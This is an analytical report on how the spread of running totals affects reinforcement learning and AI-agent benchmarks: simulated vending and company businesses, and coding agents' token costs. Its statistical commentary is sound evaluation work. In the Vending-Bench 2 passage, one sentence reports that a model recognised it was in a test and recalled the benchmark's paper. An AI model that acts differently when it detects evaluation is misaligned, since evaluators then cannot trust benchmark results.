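One remedy is to transform the accumulated reward so that its increments become ergodic, and then train an ordinary algorithm on those increments. If the rule behind the rewards is known, the transformation follows from it. An additive gamble needs none, and a multiplicative one needs the logarithm. Otherwise the program has to estimate the transformation from data. Baumann and colleagues do this by checking how the size of the next change depends on the current level u. If v(u) is the mean squared change at level u, the transformation is

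h(x) = ∫ du/√v(u),

with the integral running up to x. It compresses the scale where changes are large and stretches it where they are small, so that the transformed changes have about the same size everywhere. In the coin toss, √v(u) is proportional to u, and integrating 1/u gives the logarithm. With a transformation estimated from one run at full stake, PPO reached a median of 17,517.

This method needs a complete record of a run before learning can start. Its transformation depends only on the accumulated reward, but in a realistic task it might also have to vary with the agent's situation and actions. On a pole-balancing task, the method did slightly better than standard training. On a simulated robot arm, only the agent with the transformation still succeeded after the researchers lengthened one part of the arm. The wrong transformation can hurt performance. PPO learned never to bet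 when trained with an exponential one, which is common in research on risk-averse learning.

The algorithm in *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) maximises a weighted mix of the expected total reward and the long-run growth rate. It estimates the growth rate with a modified geometric mean, adding up the rewards in a window of N steps and taking the Nth root of the sum, keeping its sign. (For the coin toss, the ordinary geometric mean of the two factors is √(1.5 × 0.6) = 0.949, the typical player's factor per toss.) The algorithm does not require the transformation as an input, but the theory behind it assumes that one exists. The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes robots that can break beyond repair. The user has to choose the weight and the window length.

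A third approach presents the program with the same choice many times within one training episode, so that its training includes the compounding of gains and losses. The program has to learn how the situation changes over time, which is hard in complex environments. In their 2026 review of the three approaches, Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have so far tried them only on fairly simple tasks, and that there is no principled way yet to measure how far a task departs from ergodicity.

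None of this helps with an agent whose deviations from budget follow an unbiased random walk. The walk's increments are already ergodic, so they need no transformation, and the spread of the total remains.

### The economists' objection

The coin toss is also central to a dispute in economics. Ergodicity economics, a research programme associated mainly with the physicist Ole Peters, holds that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) contrasts this with the standard theory, in which people maximise the expected value of utility, the subjective worth of money. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that an expected value is meaningful only for a large group or an ergodic quantity, and that an individual's wealth is neither.

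Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory assumes nothing about ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions by the sum of p_j U(x_j), where p_j is the probability of receiving the amount x_j and U(x_j) is its utility. This works for a decision that one person makes only once, and nobody has to receive the average. The theory does not recommend the coin toss either. The economist Roger Farmer points out in *The Peters Paradox* that a person with logarithmic utility would refuse it, by the same calculation that gave −0.053 per toss.

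Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which choosing by growth rate is absurd. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a small fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 0.9999 per round, and otherwise by 10^−200,000. Almost everyone would choose B, because the probability of ending up with $10 million is above 0.999. But the average change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B (own calculation), so a person choosing by growth rate would pick A.

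A one-in-10,000 disaster is very unlikely to happen in three rounds, so the long-run growth rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. Someone with logarithmic utility would also choose A, but expected utility theory allows other utility functions. The example is extreme, but for AI agents too, a long-run growth rate is a good guide only if the horizon is long enough for the rare losses to matter.

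In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Matthew Ford and John Kay describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new justification, and argue that any general theory of decisions needs psychology. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) is harsher. Eleven ergodicity economists answered Ford and Kay in a *Reply* (2023), arguing that the critique misunderstands their theory and that laboratory experiments support it where it differs from expected utility theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay maintain that their criticism remains unanswered.

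Collins describes one such experiment, by Skjold and colleagues, in which people chose between gambles in an additive and a multiplicative setting. Growth optimisation predicts a risk-aversion parameter of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and the estimates were 0.1 and about 1. Collins calls this a strong result despite doubts about the design, which had a complicated payment scheme and used abstract images instead of numbers. Doctor and colleagues had objected to an earlier experiment of this kind, arguing that multiplicative gambles are harder to assess and that this difficulty alone could make people more cautious.

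How people make decisions matters less for software. Baumann and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that the growth criterion suits machines because it does not depend on psychology. Someone still has to decide whether the machine should maximise long-run growth.

### When the operator receives the average

Peters and Gell-Mann accept that the expected value can be relevant to a member of a large group that shares its resources. A company that pays for many agents from one account is in a similar position. If the runs' deviations from budget simply add up, the company pays the average deviation times the number of runs, regardless of which runs overspent. This doesn't help a customer who depends on a single run. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a passenger in a self-driving car, who gains nothing from a good average over all journeys if this one ends in a crash.

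With multiplicative growth, when players pool their money also matters. Peters and Adamou consider a group of N members with independent fluctuations who pool their resources and share them equally after every step. This reduces the fluctuations from σ to σ/√N and raises the long-run growth rate to μ − σ²/(2N). In the coin toss, two players who do this lose only about 0.2% per toss, and three gain about 1.6% (own calculation). Players who share only at the end do much worse. To get close to the expected value, their pool must include some extremely lucky players, and after 1,000 tosses fewer than one player in 10^40 is that lucky (own calculation).

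All of this assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for copies of one model. They have the same training and often the same instructions, so if a price list is ambiguous, many of them may misread it in the same way. Peters and Adamou allow for shared conditions by giving every pair of members the same correlation ρ. Applied to the running totals of N agents, each with variance σ²T, this means that the variance of their sum contains N terms of σ²T and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ²T. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average deviation per run:

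σ²T(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

When ρ = 0, the variance is σ²T/N, as for independent runs. If ρ is positive, it cannot fall below ρσ²T, however many runs the operator adds. The table gives the corresponding standard deviation for σ = 1 and T = 10,000 (own calculation).

| Correlation ρ | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 33 | 14 | 10 |
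| 0.1 | 100 | 44 | 33 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 74 | 71 | 71 |

With a correlation of 0.1, no number of copies gives more precision than 10 independent runs. The standard deviation for the whole account is N times the figure in the table. For 100 runs, it is about 3,300 units, compared with 1,000 if the errors were independent.

A correlation of 0.01 between agents would be hard to notice when comparing two of them, but it makes the average over 10,000 runs ten times less precise than if the runs were independent. The correlation is easier to detect from how much the fleet's average varies between batches. If the variance of the average of 100 agents is 12% of a single agent's variance, rather than the 1% expected under independence, the correlation is about 0.11 (own calculation). This estimate needs many batches and can't detect errors that are the same in every batch. For example, if all copies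 overspend by the same amount at every step, the result is a systematic drift that pooling does not reduce.

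## Simulated businesses run by agents for a year

A business's balance is a running total of its daily profits and losses. Several research groups have had language models run the same simulated business a few times, so readers can compare an agent's individual runs with their average.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a model $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The model looks for wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices and arranges for someone to restock the machine. Its score is its net worth at the end, counting cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at wholesale price. Each model had five runs. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model could not pay the daily fee for 10 days in a row.

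Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean net worth, $2,218, but only three of its five runs ended above the starting $500. Its worst run ended at $476. The three profitable runs must therefore have averaged at least $3,370 (own calculation). In the worst cases, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and never recovered.

The limit on messages also meant that runs covered different amounts of simulated time, because some actions take five minutes and others five hours. The longest-lasting model, o3-mini, reached day 222, while the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run covered about 18 days. The spread of a running total depends on how much time the run covers, so a mean over such runs is hard to interpret.

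### Current results

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for one simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may now cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon was first in mid-November 2026 with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol over six runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

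Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recognised it was in a test and recalled the benchmark's paper. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid 40% more for the same goods. If a habit like this recurs in every run, it lowers the mean result, and averaging over more runs would not remove the effect.

The coin toss in the previous section had a mean far above the typical result because winnings compounded. A single vending machine has a limited number of customers, so its profit adds up rather than compounding. The leaderboard can also show the geometric mean, which would be far below the arithmetic mean if a few runs had ended with far more money than the rest. GPT-6 Astra is listed at $15,515 ± $1,074. If the ± is a standard deviation, its two means should differ by only about $37 (own calculation).

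*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, and the company goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Each model had three runs. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had a run that finished with more than $1 million, and their best runs ended with $12.6 million, $11.3 million and $2.4 million. A simple rule-based program, which Chen and colleagues tuned by searching over its settings, made $15.8 million.

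The ranking uses each model's best run. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If those two runs count as zero, its mean final cash is about $3.8 million and its median is zero (own calculation).

In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The machines share a warehouse, and each visit to restock one costs 35 yuan. All 15 runs, three for each of five models, ended with more than the starting capital. GPT-6.1 Sol beat a rule-based program in all three of its runs, and no other model beat it in any run. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly over days 136–165 than over days 16–45.

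Andon Labs has since run a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money within 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models, so over such a short period the average profit mostly measures how little a model spent.

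### Averaging profit over the days of a run

Most of these benchmarks rank models by how much money they have at the end. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports the time average of the running total. Its vending simulation, AHA-Vending, lasts 365 days, and each model runs it five times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator). At each decision, the agent receives its instructions, the current state of the business and at most eight summaries of recent events. The simulation has an incident setting, with refunds, phishing, machine faults and delayed deliveries, and a nominal setting without them.

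If p_s(d) is the cumulative net profit of seed s at the end of day d, the time-averaged profit is

A_s = (p_s(1) + p_s(2) + ... + p_s(365))/365.

A run ends on day 365, when net profit falls to −$500 (bankruptcy), or after 20 days without a successful order. If it ends early, its profit stays fixed at the final value for the remaining days. The time average uses the same formula as for the random walk in the first section, so early profits count for more. A profit of $100 on the first day adds $100 to the average, while the same profit on the last day adds 27 cents.

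Cheng and colleagues also report the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from an earlier peak. The starting profit of zero counts as a possible peak. The table gives their results for the nominal setting, averaged over five seeds. The ratio in the fourth column was calculated for this report.

| Model | Final profit | Time average | Time average ÷ final | Drawdown | Profit per day, days 0–90 | Profit per day, days 275–365 |
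|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5,530 | $2,634 | 0.48 | $742 | $12.80 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2,643 | $1,237 | 0.47 | $125 | $5.69 | $7.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,972 | $1,192 | 0.60 | $728 | $5.89 | $2.86 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | $495 | −$10 | −0.02 | $702 | −$3.34 | $2.83 |

A business that earns the same amount every day has a time average of half its final profit. GPT-5.4's time average is slightly below half because its earnings rose during the year, and Kimi K2.6's is above half because its earnings fell. Kimi K2.6 waited more and restocked less as the year went on. The two models have almost the same time average but very different drawdowns.

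The rule for runs that end early can make an agent that stops look better than it should. Cheng and colleagues tested a scripted routine that earned $1,365 on average but stopped after an average of 101 days. If it earned the money at an even pace, its time average over the whole year would be about $1,180 (own calculation). That is close to the time average for GPT-5.4, which operated all year and earned nearly twice as much as the routine.

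### Three recoveries and two bankruptcies

Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended the nominal year with an average profit of $495, but its time average was −$10. It repeatedly bought or tried to stock products that did not fit the machine's small slots. In three runs it eventually found a workable way to stock the machine and recovered, but in the other two it went bankrupt.

The bankrupt runs ended at about −$500 each, so the three recovering runs must have averaged about $1,158 (own calculation). The average of $495 per machine is relevant to an owner who has many such machines and pays all the bills. Someone with a single machine would more likely either make a good profit or lose the whole stake. The chance of bankruptcy is very uncertain, since two bankruptcies in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 5% and 85%.

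The mean of the five results, $495, is at most 1.2 standard errors above zero, so even the sign of the true mean is uncertain (own calculation). If the three recovering runs had all ended at exactly $1,158, the standard deviation of the five results would be about $908 and the standard error of their mean $406. Any differences between the three would make both figures larger.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the negative time average to late recovery, but the two bankruptcies also contribute, because those runs count as about −$500 on every day after they ended. If both fell to that floor in a straight line and reached it between day 100 and day 250, their time averages would be between −$430 and −$330. The recovering runs would then need time averages of about $200 to $270 to give −$10 overall (own calculation). That is about a fifth of their final profit, well below one half, so they did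 recover late, but their own time averages would be positive.

The published −$10 is an average over both seeds and days. Averaging the five profits on each day and then averaging the resulting curve gives the same figure. This average does not show how the individual runs differ. A separate plot of the five runs shows the split.

### Nearly equal means, very different spreads

For the incident setting, Cheng and colleagues publish a 95% interval for each model's mean. With five seeds, the interval is the mean ± 2.776s/√5, where s is the standard deviation between runs, so s is half the interval's width multiplied by 0.805. The table shows the six models with a positive mean profit and an interval that gives an informative value of s. The standard deviations are this report's own calculations.

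| Model | Mean profit | 95% interval for the mean | Standard deviation between runs | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | $2,884 | $2,436 to $3,332 | $361 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,834 | $824 to $4,844 | $1,619 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,433 | $1,484 to $3,383 | $765 | 5 of 5 |
| Hy3 Preview | $1,555 | $670 to $2,441 | $713 | 1 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $747 | −$287 to $1,782 | $833 | 5 of 5 |
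| GPT-5.4 | $338 | −$48 to $724 | $311 | 5 of 5 |

GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by only $50 in mean profit, but Claude Opus 4.6's results are 4.5 times as spread out. A company with hundreds of independent machines could treat the two models as equivalent. For someone with one machine, the interval for the next run is more relevant, and it is √6, or about 2.4, times as wide as the interval for the mean. It runs from about $1,790 to $3,980 for GLM 5.1 and from about −$2,090 to $7,760 for Claude Opus 4.6 (own calculation, assuming normally distributed results). The normal distribution is only a rough guide, because a run stops at −$500 and so cannot reach the lower end of the second interval.

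### Comparison with a pure random walk

For an unbiased random walk, the final value and the time average are closely related because they contain the same increments. The final value S_T gives each increment a weight of 1, and the time average A_T gives increment i a weight of (T − i + 1)/T. Multiplying the weights and adding them up gives a covariance of σ²(T + 1)/2. Dividing by the two standard deviations, with the variance of the time average from the first section, gives the correlation

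√(3(T + 1)/(2(2T + 1))),

which is 0.87 for 365 days and approaches √3/2 as the horizon grows (own calculation).

Two normally distributed quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. For ρ = √3/2 this probability is 1/6, so the final value and the time average differ in sign in one run out of six. In one run out of twelve, the final value is positive and the time average negative, as with Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. The same probabilities apply to averages over five independent walks. A profit at the end of a year spent mostly at a loss is therefore not by itself evidence that an agent learned anything.

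The ratio of time average to final value also does not show whether a business followed a random walk or had steady earnings. Among random walks that end at a given value, the time average is about half that value on average, the same as for a business with steady earnings. The time average of a single walk can be far from half the final value, with a standard deviation of σ√(T/12) (own calculation).

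Systematic profit is one feature of the data that rules out an unbiased random walk, whose expected value is zero at any horizon. GLM 5.1's mean profit is about 18 standard errors above zero (own calculation). Its profit drifts upward by about $7.90 per day, and over a year this drift affects the total far more than chance does.

Bankruptcy also departs from the random walk model, because a walk at −$500 is as likely to rise as to fall, but a bankrupt business stays where it is. This floor alone cannot explain a positive mean. If an unbiased walk stops at −$500 in two runs out of five, the other three must average about $333 to keep the expected value at zero (own calculation), whereas Doubao's recovering runs averaged $1,158. With so few runs, the difference could still be luck. The level of the floor also depends on the starting capital, and Cheng and colleagues found that a business with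 a larger starting balance can lose money for longer before going bankrupt.

The third is learning, which changes the average increment during a run. Doubao's average result went from a loss of $3.34 per day in the first 90 days to a profit of $2.83 per day in the last 90. Such a change could be chance, but the action records show that the recovering runs had changed how they stocked the machine. Kimi K2.6's average profit fell from $5.89 to $2.86 per day as its routine lapsed.

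The spread between runs could still come from something like a random walk around the systematic profit. The standard deviation between the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 would then grow with the square root of time and reach half its final value after a quarter of the year. Alternatively, each run might settle on a good or bad supplier early and earn at its own constant rate from then on. The standard deviation would then grow in proportion to time and be only a quarter of its final value after a quarter of the year (own calculation). This second case is like that of the operator in the first section who tosses a coin before each run to choose a configuration. The final balances are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the daily figures.

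### What three or five runs can establish

Shi and colleagues compare models' consistency using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 45.6% for Kimi K3 and around 11% for three other models (the DeepSeek figure was calculated for this report).

| Model | Mean net assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 34.09 | 11% |
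| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 16.70 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 27.20 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 11.33 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 41.75 | 45.6% |

Three runs are too few to show that Kimi K3 is really less consistent. For normally distributed results, two standard deviations from three runs each must differ by a factor of 6.2 to be significant at the 5% level, and here the factor is 4.1. Kimi K3 is also the most variable of five models, and the extremes of a group differ more on average than a random pair does. If all five models had the same true coefficient of variation, the largest measured value would still be at least 4.1 times the smallest 44% of the time (own calculation, treating differences in relative spread like differences in standard deviation).

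With five runs each, the required factor falls to 3.1. The factor of 4.5 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 exceeds it, although this pair also stands out among ten models. Either way, the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one after five runs, and 0.5 to 6.3 times after three (own calculation, 95% intervals).

In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol's mean is ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash's by about seven standard errors, which is convincing even with three runs. GLM-5.3-Flash's mean is ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by only 0.8 standard errors, so a repeat could easily reverse their order (own calculation).

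The top of the Vending-Bench 2 table is similarly uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970. If the ± $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra is a standard deviation and five runs of Gemini 4 Carbon vary as much, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five by chance. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5, at $11,182 ± $2,094, is 4.1 standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations, but only 1.8 if they are standard errors (own calculation).

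Shi and colleagues used one simulated world with the same seed for all their model runs, and Chen and colleagues also used a single seed. The differences between runs therefore come mainly from the models' decisions and their consequences. In AutoVend, the rule-based program's result varied by only 1.1% across three seeds, but an agent that depends on a few popular products might be more sensitive to the seed.

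### What to publish

Benchmarks should publish the daily balance of every run. Chen and colleagues plot all three runs of each model and release the agents' action records, so a reader can see that GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million came from one of its three runs. If a benchmark reports only the best run, the score also tends to rise with the number of runs. A model with a one-in-three chance of surviving each run has a 70% chance of surviving at least one of three runs, and an 87% chance of surviving at least one of five (own calculation).

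The median and the lower quantiles are the most relevant statistics for someone who will run the agent once. With five runs, a benchmark can report no more than the five results in order, and the next run has a one in six chance of being worse than all of them. To be 95% sure that the worst result lies in the bottom tenth of the agent's possible results, a benchmark needs 29 runs (own calculation). At the API prices Andon Labs reports, those runs would cost about $3,000 for GPT-6 Sol and $23,500 for GPT-6 Astra.

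Drawdown measures how much money an owner might see a business lose from its peak before the run ends. In CEO-Bench, a GPT-5.5 run reached $6.58 million, but none of that model's three runs ended with more than about $33,000, so that run lost at least $6.5 million from its peak. Drawdown has to be calculated for each run before averaging, because runs lose money at different times and the average curve smooths out their falls. An unbiased random walk has an expected final value of zero, but its average drawdown is about 1.25σ√T (own calculation, for long runs). A large drawdown can therefore come from chance alone, so the figure needs to be reported with the horizon T and the daily variability σ.

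Survival results should give the last day of each run and the reason it ended. Hy3 Preview made an average profit of $1,555 in the incident setting, yet four of its five runs stopped because the agent went 20 days without a successful order. An average number of days hides why runs ended and treats the end of the simulation as the end of the business. Qwen 3.7 Max has a survival time of 500.0 ± 0.0 days in CEO-Bench because all three of its runs reached the final day. Three runs without a bankruptcy are compatible with a bankruptcy rate of up to 63% per run, and five such runs with a rate of up to 45% (own calculation, 95% upper limits).

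## Token bills of coding agents

An agent's operating cost is also a running total, and it is easier to study than a business's profit because the provider meters every call to the model. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output).

In this section, a step is one call to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it resends the whole history each time, including the instructions, the model's earlier messages and the output of its tools. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, compares this accumulated text, called the context, to a snowball. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, studied coding agents at the software company JetBrains and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

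Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and 1,000 tokens of new text are added to its context before each call. The agent then reads 5,000 + 1,000t tokens on call t. It reads 1.5 million tokens over 50 calls and 21.1 million over 200, so four times as many calls cost about 14 times as much (own calculation).

Caching makes the repeated reading cheaper. The provider stores its processing of a context and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 prices of $1.25 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. Cached input was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work. For Kimi K3, however, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports that output made up 2.7% of tokens but 51.1% of the cost.

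### What the 30-fold difference compares

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects in which an agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Each model attempted each problem four times with the same agent software. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have newer successors. On average, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

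According to the paper's abstract, one run may use as many as 30 times the tokens that another run needs for the same task. The abstract does not specify whether those runs used the same model, which matters because Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Smith, writing for the Stanford lab to which several of the researchers belong, specifies that the same agent was doing the same task, so the 30-fold figure is a ratio between two repeat runs. It is the most extreme ratio across the study's 4,000 combinations of model and problem, and the paper does not break it down further.

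For each model and problem, Bai and colleagues divided the cost of the most expensive of the four runs by that of the cheapest, and this ratio averaged about 2. If the logarithm of cost is normally distributed, this corresponds to a geometric standard deviation of about 1.37, so roughly two thirds of runs cost between 0.73 and 1.37 times the median. If every model and problem had this spread, the largest of 4,000 ratios would be only about 6 (own calculation). A ratio as high as 30 suggests that some problems have far more variable costs, or that one run stopped almost at once. Bai and colleagues did find that costs varied more between runs on the expensive problems.

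More expensive runs did not reliably succeed more often. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files more often. The runs compared used the same model on the same problem, but the extra tokens were not necessarily wasted, because a run that goes wrong early may need them to recover.

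### How the task description affects spending

Smékal kept the model fixed and varied the task description. Kimi K3 worked on five SWE-bench Verified problems, each with twelve descriptions and three levels of thinking effort. Each combination was repeated 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs. The full description had eight sections, including requirements and test scenarios. Reducing it to a header and a plain account of what the user needs raised spending by 29.7%, with a 90% interval from 5.1% to 58.7%, though a 95% interval would just include zero. The increase ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another, so the average poorly predicts the increase on any particular task.

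Repeat runs with the same description had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34, close to the 1.37 implied by the study of eight models. No description measurably changed this relative spread. The spread in dollars, however, rose almost in proportion to the average cost, so Smékal's conclusion that the prompt does not change the variance holds only for relative variation. A description that raises average cost by 29.7% would raise the standard deviation in dollars by about 32% (own calculation from Smékal's fitted slope).

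Small savings are hard to detect when repeats vary so much. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares cleaner and messier versions of the same code, with ten runs per task on each version. The difference in input tokens ranged from −47% to +44% across 27 tasks, and according to the paper, a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise. If repeats have a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 13%, even when the code has no effect (own calculation).

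### Why the spread can grow faster than in a simple walk

In the example above, the forecast context at call t is 5,000 + 1,000t tokens. Some tool outputs are longer than expected and others shorter. Let X_i be the actual addition before call i minus the forecast addition. If these differences are independent and have mean zero and variance σ², the context's deviation from forecast at call t, S_t = X_1 + … + X_t, is an unbiased random walk.

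Each call reads the whole context, so the deviation of the total bill after T calls, counting input tokens at full price, is

B_T = S_1 + S_2 + ... + S_T.

This is T times the time average from the first section. Its variance is therefore T² times as large:

Var(B_T) = σ²T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6,

which is close to σ²T³/3 for large T. An unexpected 1,000 tokens before the first of 50 calls adds 50,000 tokens to the bill, while the same 1,000 tokens before the last call adds only 1,000.

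If σ is 1,000 tokens, the bill for T = 50 has a variance of 42,925σ² and a standard deviation of about 207,000 tokens. For T = 200, the variance is 2,686,700σ² and the standard deviation is about 1.64 million tokens. Making the run four times as long doubles the standard deviation of the context length but multiplies the standard deviation of the bill by 7.9. The expected bill grows even faster, so the bill's standard deviation falls from 13.6% to 7.8% of the expected bill (own calculation).

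Real bills vary more than the model predicts. In the model, the standard deviation of the bill grows with T^1.5 and the expected bill with T², so the standard deviation should rise with about the 0.75th power of the expected bill. For output tokens, which are billed only once, the power would be 0.5. Smékal's fitted power was 1.08. Smékal compared different tasks and settings rather than runs of increasing length, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that independent differences in the size of additions are not the main source of variation.

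The number of calls is a likely source of variation in token bills. The model holds it fixed, but a real agent may need extra calls to recover from a mistake. In the example, a run of 55 calls instead of 50 uses 19% more tokens (own calculation). Smékal found a correlation of 0.95 between the number of calls and the cost on logarithmic scales.

### Caching and compaction

Caching reduces the spread but leaves the cubic growth in place. If reading a cached token costs a fraction c of the full price, an addition before call i costs its full price once and c times that price at each of the T − i later calls. The variance of the bill becomes

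σ²[T + cT(T − 1) + c²(T − 1)T(2T − 1)/6].

With c = 0.1, the standard deviation is equivalent to about 26,000 full-price tokens after 50 calls and 175,000 after 200. It still grows by a factor of 6.6 because the discount reduces the coefficient of the last term but doesn't change its T³ factor.

Context compaction can change how the variance of the bill grows with the number of calls, T. The agent's software deletes old parts of the context or replaces them with a summary, which limits how long an unexpected addition keeps adding to the bill. Suppose a summary of fixed length replaces the context after every 50 calls. The deviation in context length then returns to zero each time, so a run of 200 calls consists of four independent blocks. Their standard deviations of 207,000 tokens each combine to 414,000, compared with 1.64 million without compaction. With a summary after every m calls,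 the variance is about σ²Tm²/3, which grows in proportion to T, as in a simple walk.

| Standard deviation from forecast, thousand tokens | 50 calls | 200 calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length at the last call | 7.1 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Total bill, all reading at full price | 207 | 1,639 | 7.9 |
| Total bill, repeat reading at a tenth of the price | 26 | 175 | 6.6 |
| Total bill at full price, fixed-length summary after every 50 calls | 207 | 414 | 2.0 |

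All figures in the table are own calculations for σ = 1,000. They leave out output tokens and the cost of writing the summaries.

Real compaction usually leaves some of the deviation in place. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a record of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context. If each compaction in the example removes that share, 27.2% of the deviation remains after it, and the standard deviation after 200 calls is about 582,000 tokens (own calculation).

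Compaction can also raise the expected bill, because a cache works only as long as the beginning of the context stays the same. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, show that if the agent's later actions do not change, removing B tokens saves money only if

RcB > (1 − c)S,

where R is the number of remaining calls and S is the number of tokens after the removed part, which the model has to process again at full price. If an agent removes 1,000 tokens that 5,000 others follow, and c = 0.1, it needs more than 45 further calls to save money.

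Yang and colleagues also tested a common method that hides all but the ten latest tool outputs. Without a cache discount, it cut costs by 19% for one model and 25% for another. With cached input at a tenth of the price, it raised their costs by 116% and 87%. The agent may also act differently when information is missing. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) found that deleting tool output made runs longer. Compaction therefore makes the number of calls less certain, an effect the calculation above does not include.

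### Forecasting the rest of a run

Models are poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect a task and estimate how many tokens it would use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. For two of the older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

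A trial run gives a better estimate of a new task's cost than the pattern on other tasks does. When Smékal forecast the cost of a new task from the pattern on the other four, the median error was 161%. A single trial run costing 11 cents cut the error to 36%, and ten trial runs cut it to 25%.

TokenCast, a method that Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, developed, updates its forecast while the agent works. It describes a segment of consecutive calls by three numbers. These are the number of calls n, the growth in context g, and a remainder b, which is the segment's total tokens minus n times the context length at its start. When segment B follows segment A, the combined segment has

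n = n_A + n_B, g = g_A + g_B, b = b_A + b_B + n_B g_A.

The last term, n_B g_A, is the number of tokens used in B to reread what A added. If A adds 8,000 tokens and B has 20 calls, this is 160,000 tokens. This rereading also produces the cubic variance.

After each call, decision-tree models trained on earlier runs predict these numbers for the next segment and for everything after it. Their inputs include the size of the last request, the unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress. Another model predicts the remaining total directly, and a final model corrects the combined forecast. Adding the tokens already used gives a forecast for the whole run.

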